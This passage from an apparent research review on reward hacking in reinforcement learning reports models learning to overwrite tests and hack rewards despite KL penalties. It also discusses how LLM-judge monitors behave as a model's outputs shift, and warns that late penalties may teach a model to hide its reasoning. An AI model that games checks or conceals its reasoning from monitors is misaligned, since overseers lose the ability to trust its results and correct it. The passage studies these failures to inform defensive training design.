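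The experiments better support a looser form of avoidance, in which developers keep a model from learning to tamper at all. In *Countdown-Code*, removing hacks from the examples the model saw before reinforcement learning kept hacking near zero for the whole run, while the true reward rose to about 0.78. But clean examples are not enough when the loophole is easy to find. Wong and colleagues' model discovered how to overwrite the tests without any examples, so the developers would have had to close the loophole itself.

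For estimation, a monitor's accuracy on old answers is a poor guide to how well it will work. Wong and colleagues' judges performed about equally before training, but their performance differed during training because the model's answers changed in response. The results for random errors also suggest that designers should look for patterns in the monitor's mistakes before trying to reduce their number.

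Penalizing models for departing from the original model did not prevent tampering in these settings. Wong and colleagues used a KL penalty throughout, and all their unmonitored runs on the standard problems still ended in hacking. Golechha and colleagues found that models learned to hack at most of the penalty strengths tested. If the penalty also makes the reasoning less honest, it removes some of the evidence a monitor could use.

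Some small corruptions matter because a model may use what it learns from them on other tasks. This risk depends on whether the corruption gives the model a strategy to learn, rather than on the size of the error. A loophole that works on only a handful of trivial tasks teaches a strategy that the model may use where the harm is greater, and the regret on the trivial tasks would not include that harm. A checker that rejects correct answers at random teaches no strategy, even if its error rate is high. It is therefore reasonable to treat the loophole as worthless from the start, even if exploiting it does almost no harm on those tasks, but discarding every unreliably marked question would sacrifice most of the training data for little protection. If developers discover the loophole late, they have some reason to return to a version of the model from before it learned the exploit, because adding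 a penalty afterward may teach the model to hide what it already knows.
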